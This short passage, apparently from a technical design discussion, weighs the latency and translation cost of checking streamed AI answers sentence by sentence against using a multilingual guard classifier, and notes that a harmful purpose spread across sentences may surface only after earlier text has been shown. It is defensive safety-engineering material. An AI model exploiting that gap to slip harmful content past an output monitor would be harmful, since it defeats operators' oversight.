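If a sentence takes 600 ms to generate and 480 ms to translate and check, the user sees the first sentence after about 1.1 seconds. Later sentences can follow at the normal pace, because the pipeline checks each one while the model generates the next. But sending earlier text again for context increases the translation bill, and the operator can't withdraw a sentence the user has already seen if a later one reveals its harmful purpose. A multilingual guard can check smaller pieces without waiting for a translator,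 so it is the better choice for streamed answers in languages where it has performed well in tests.
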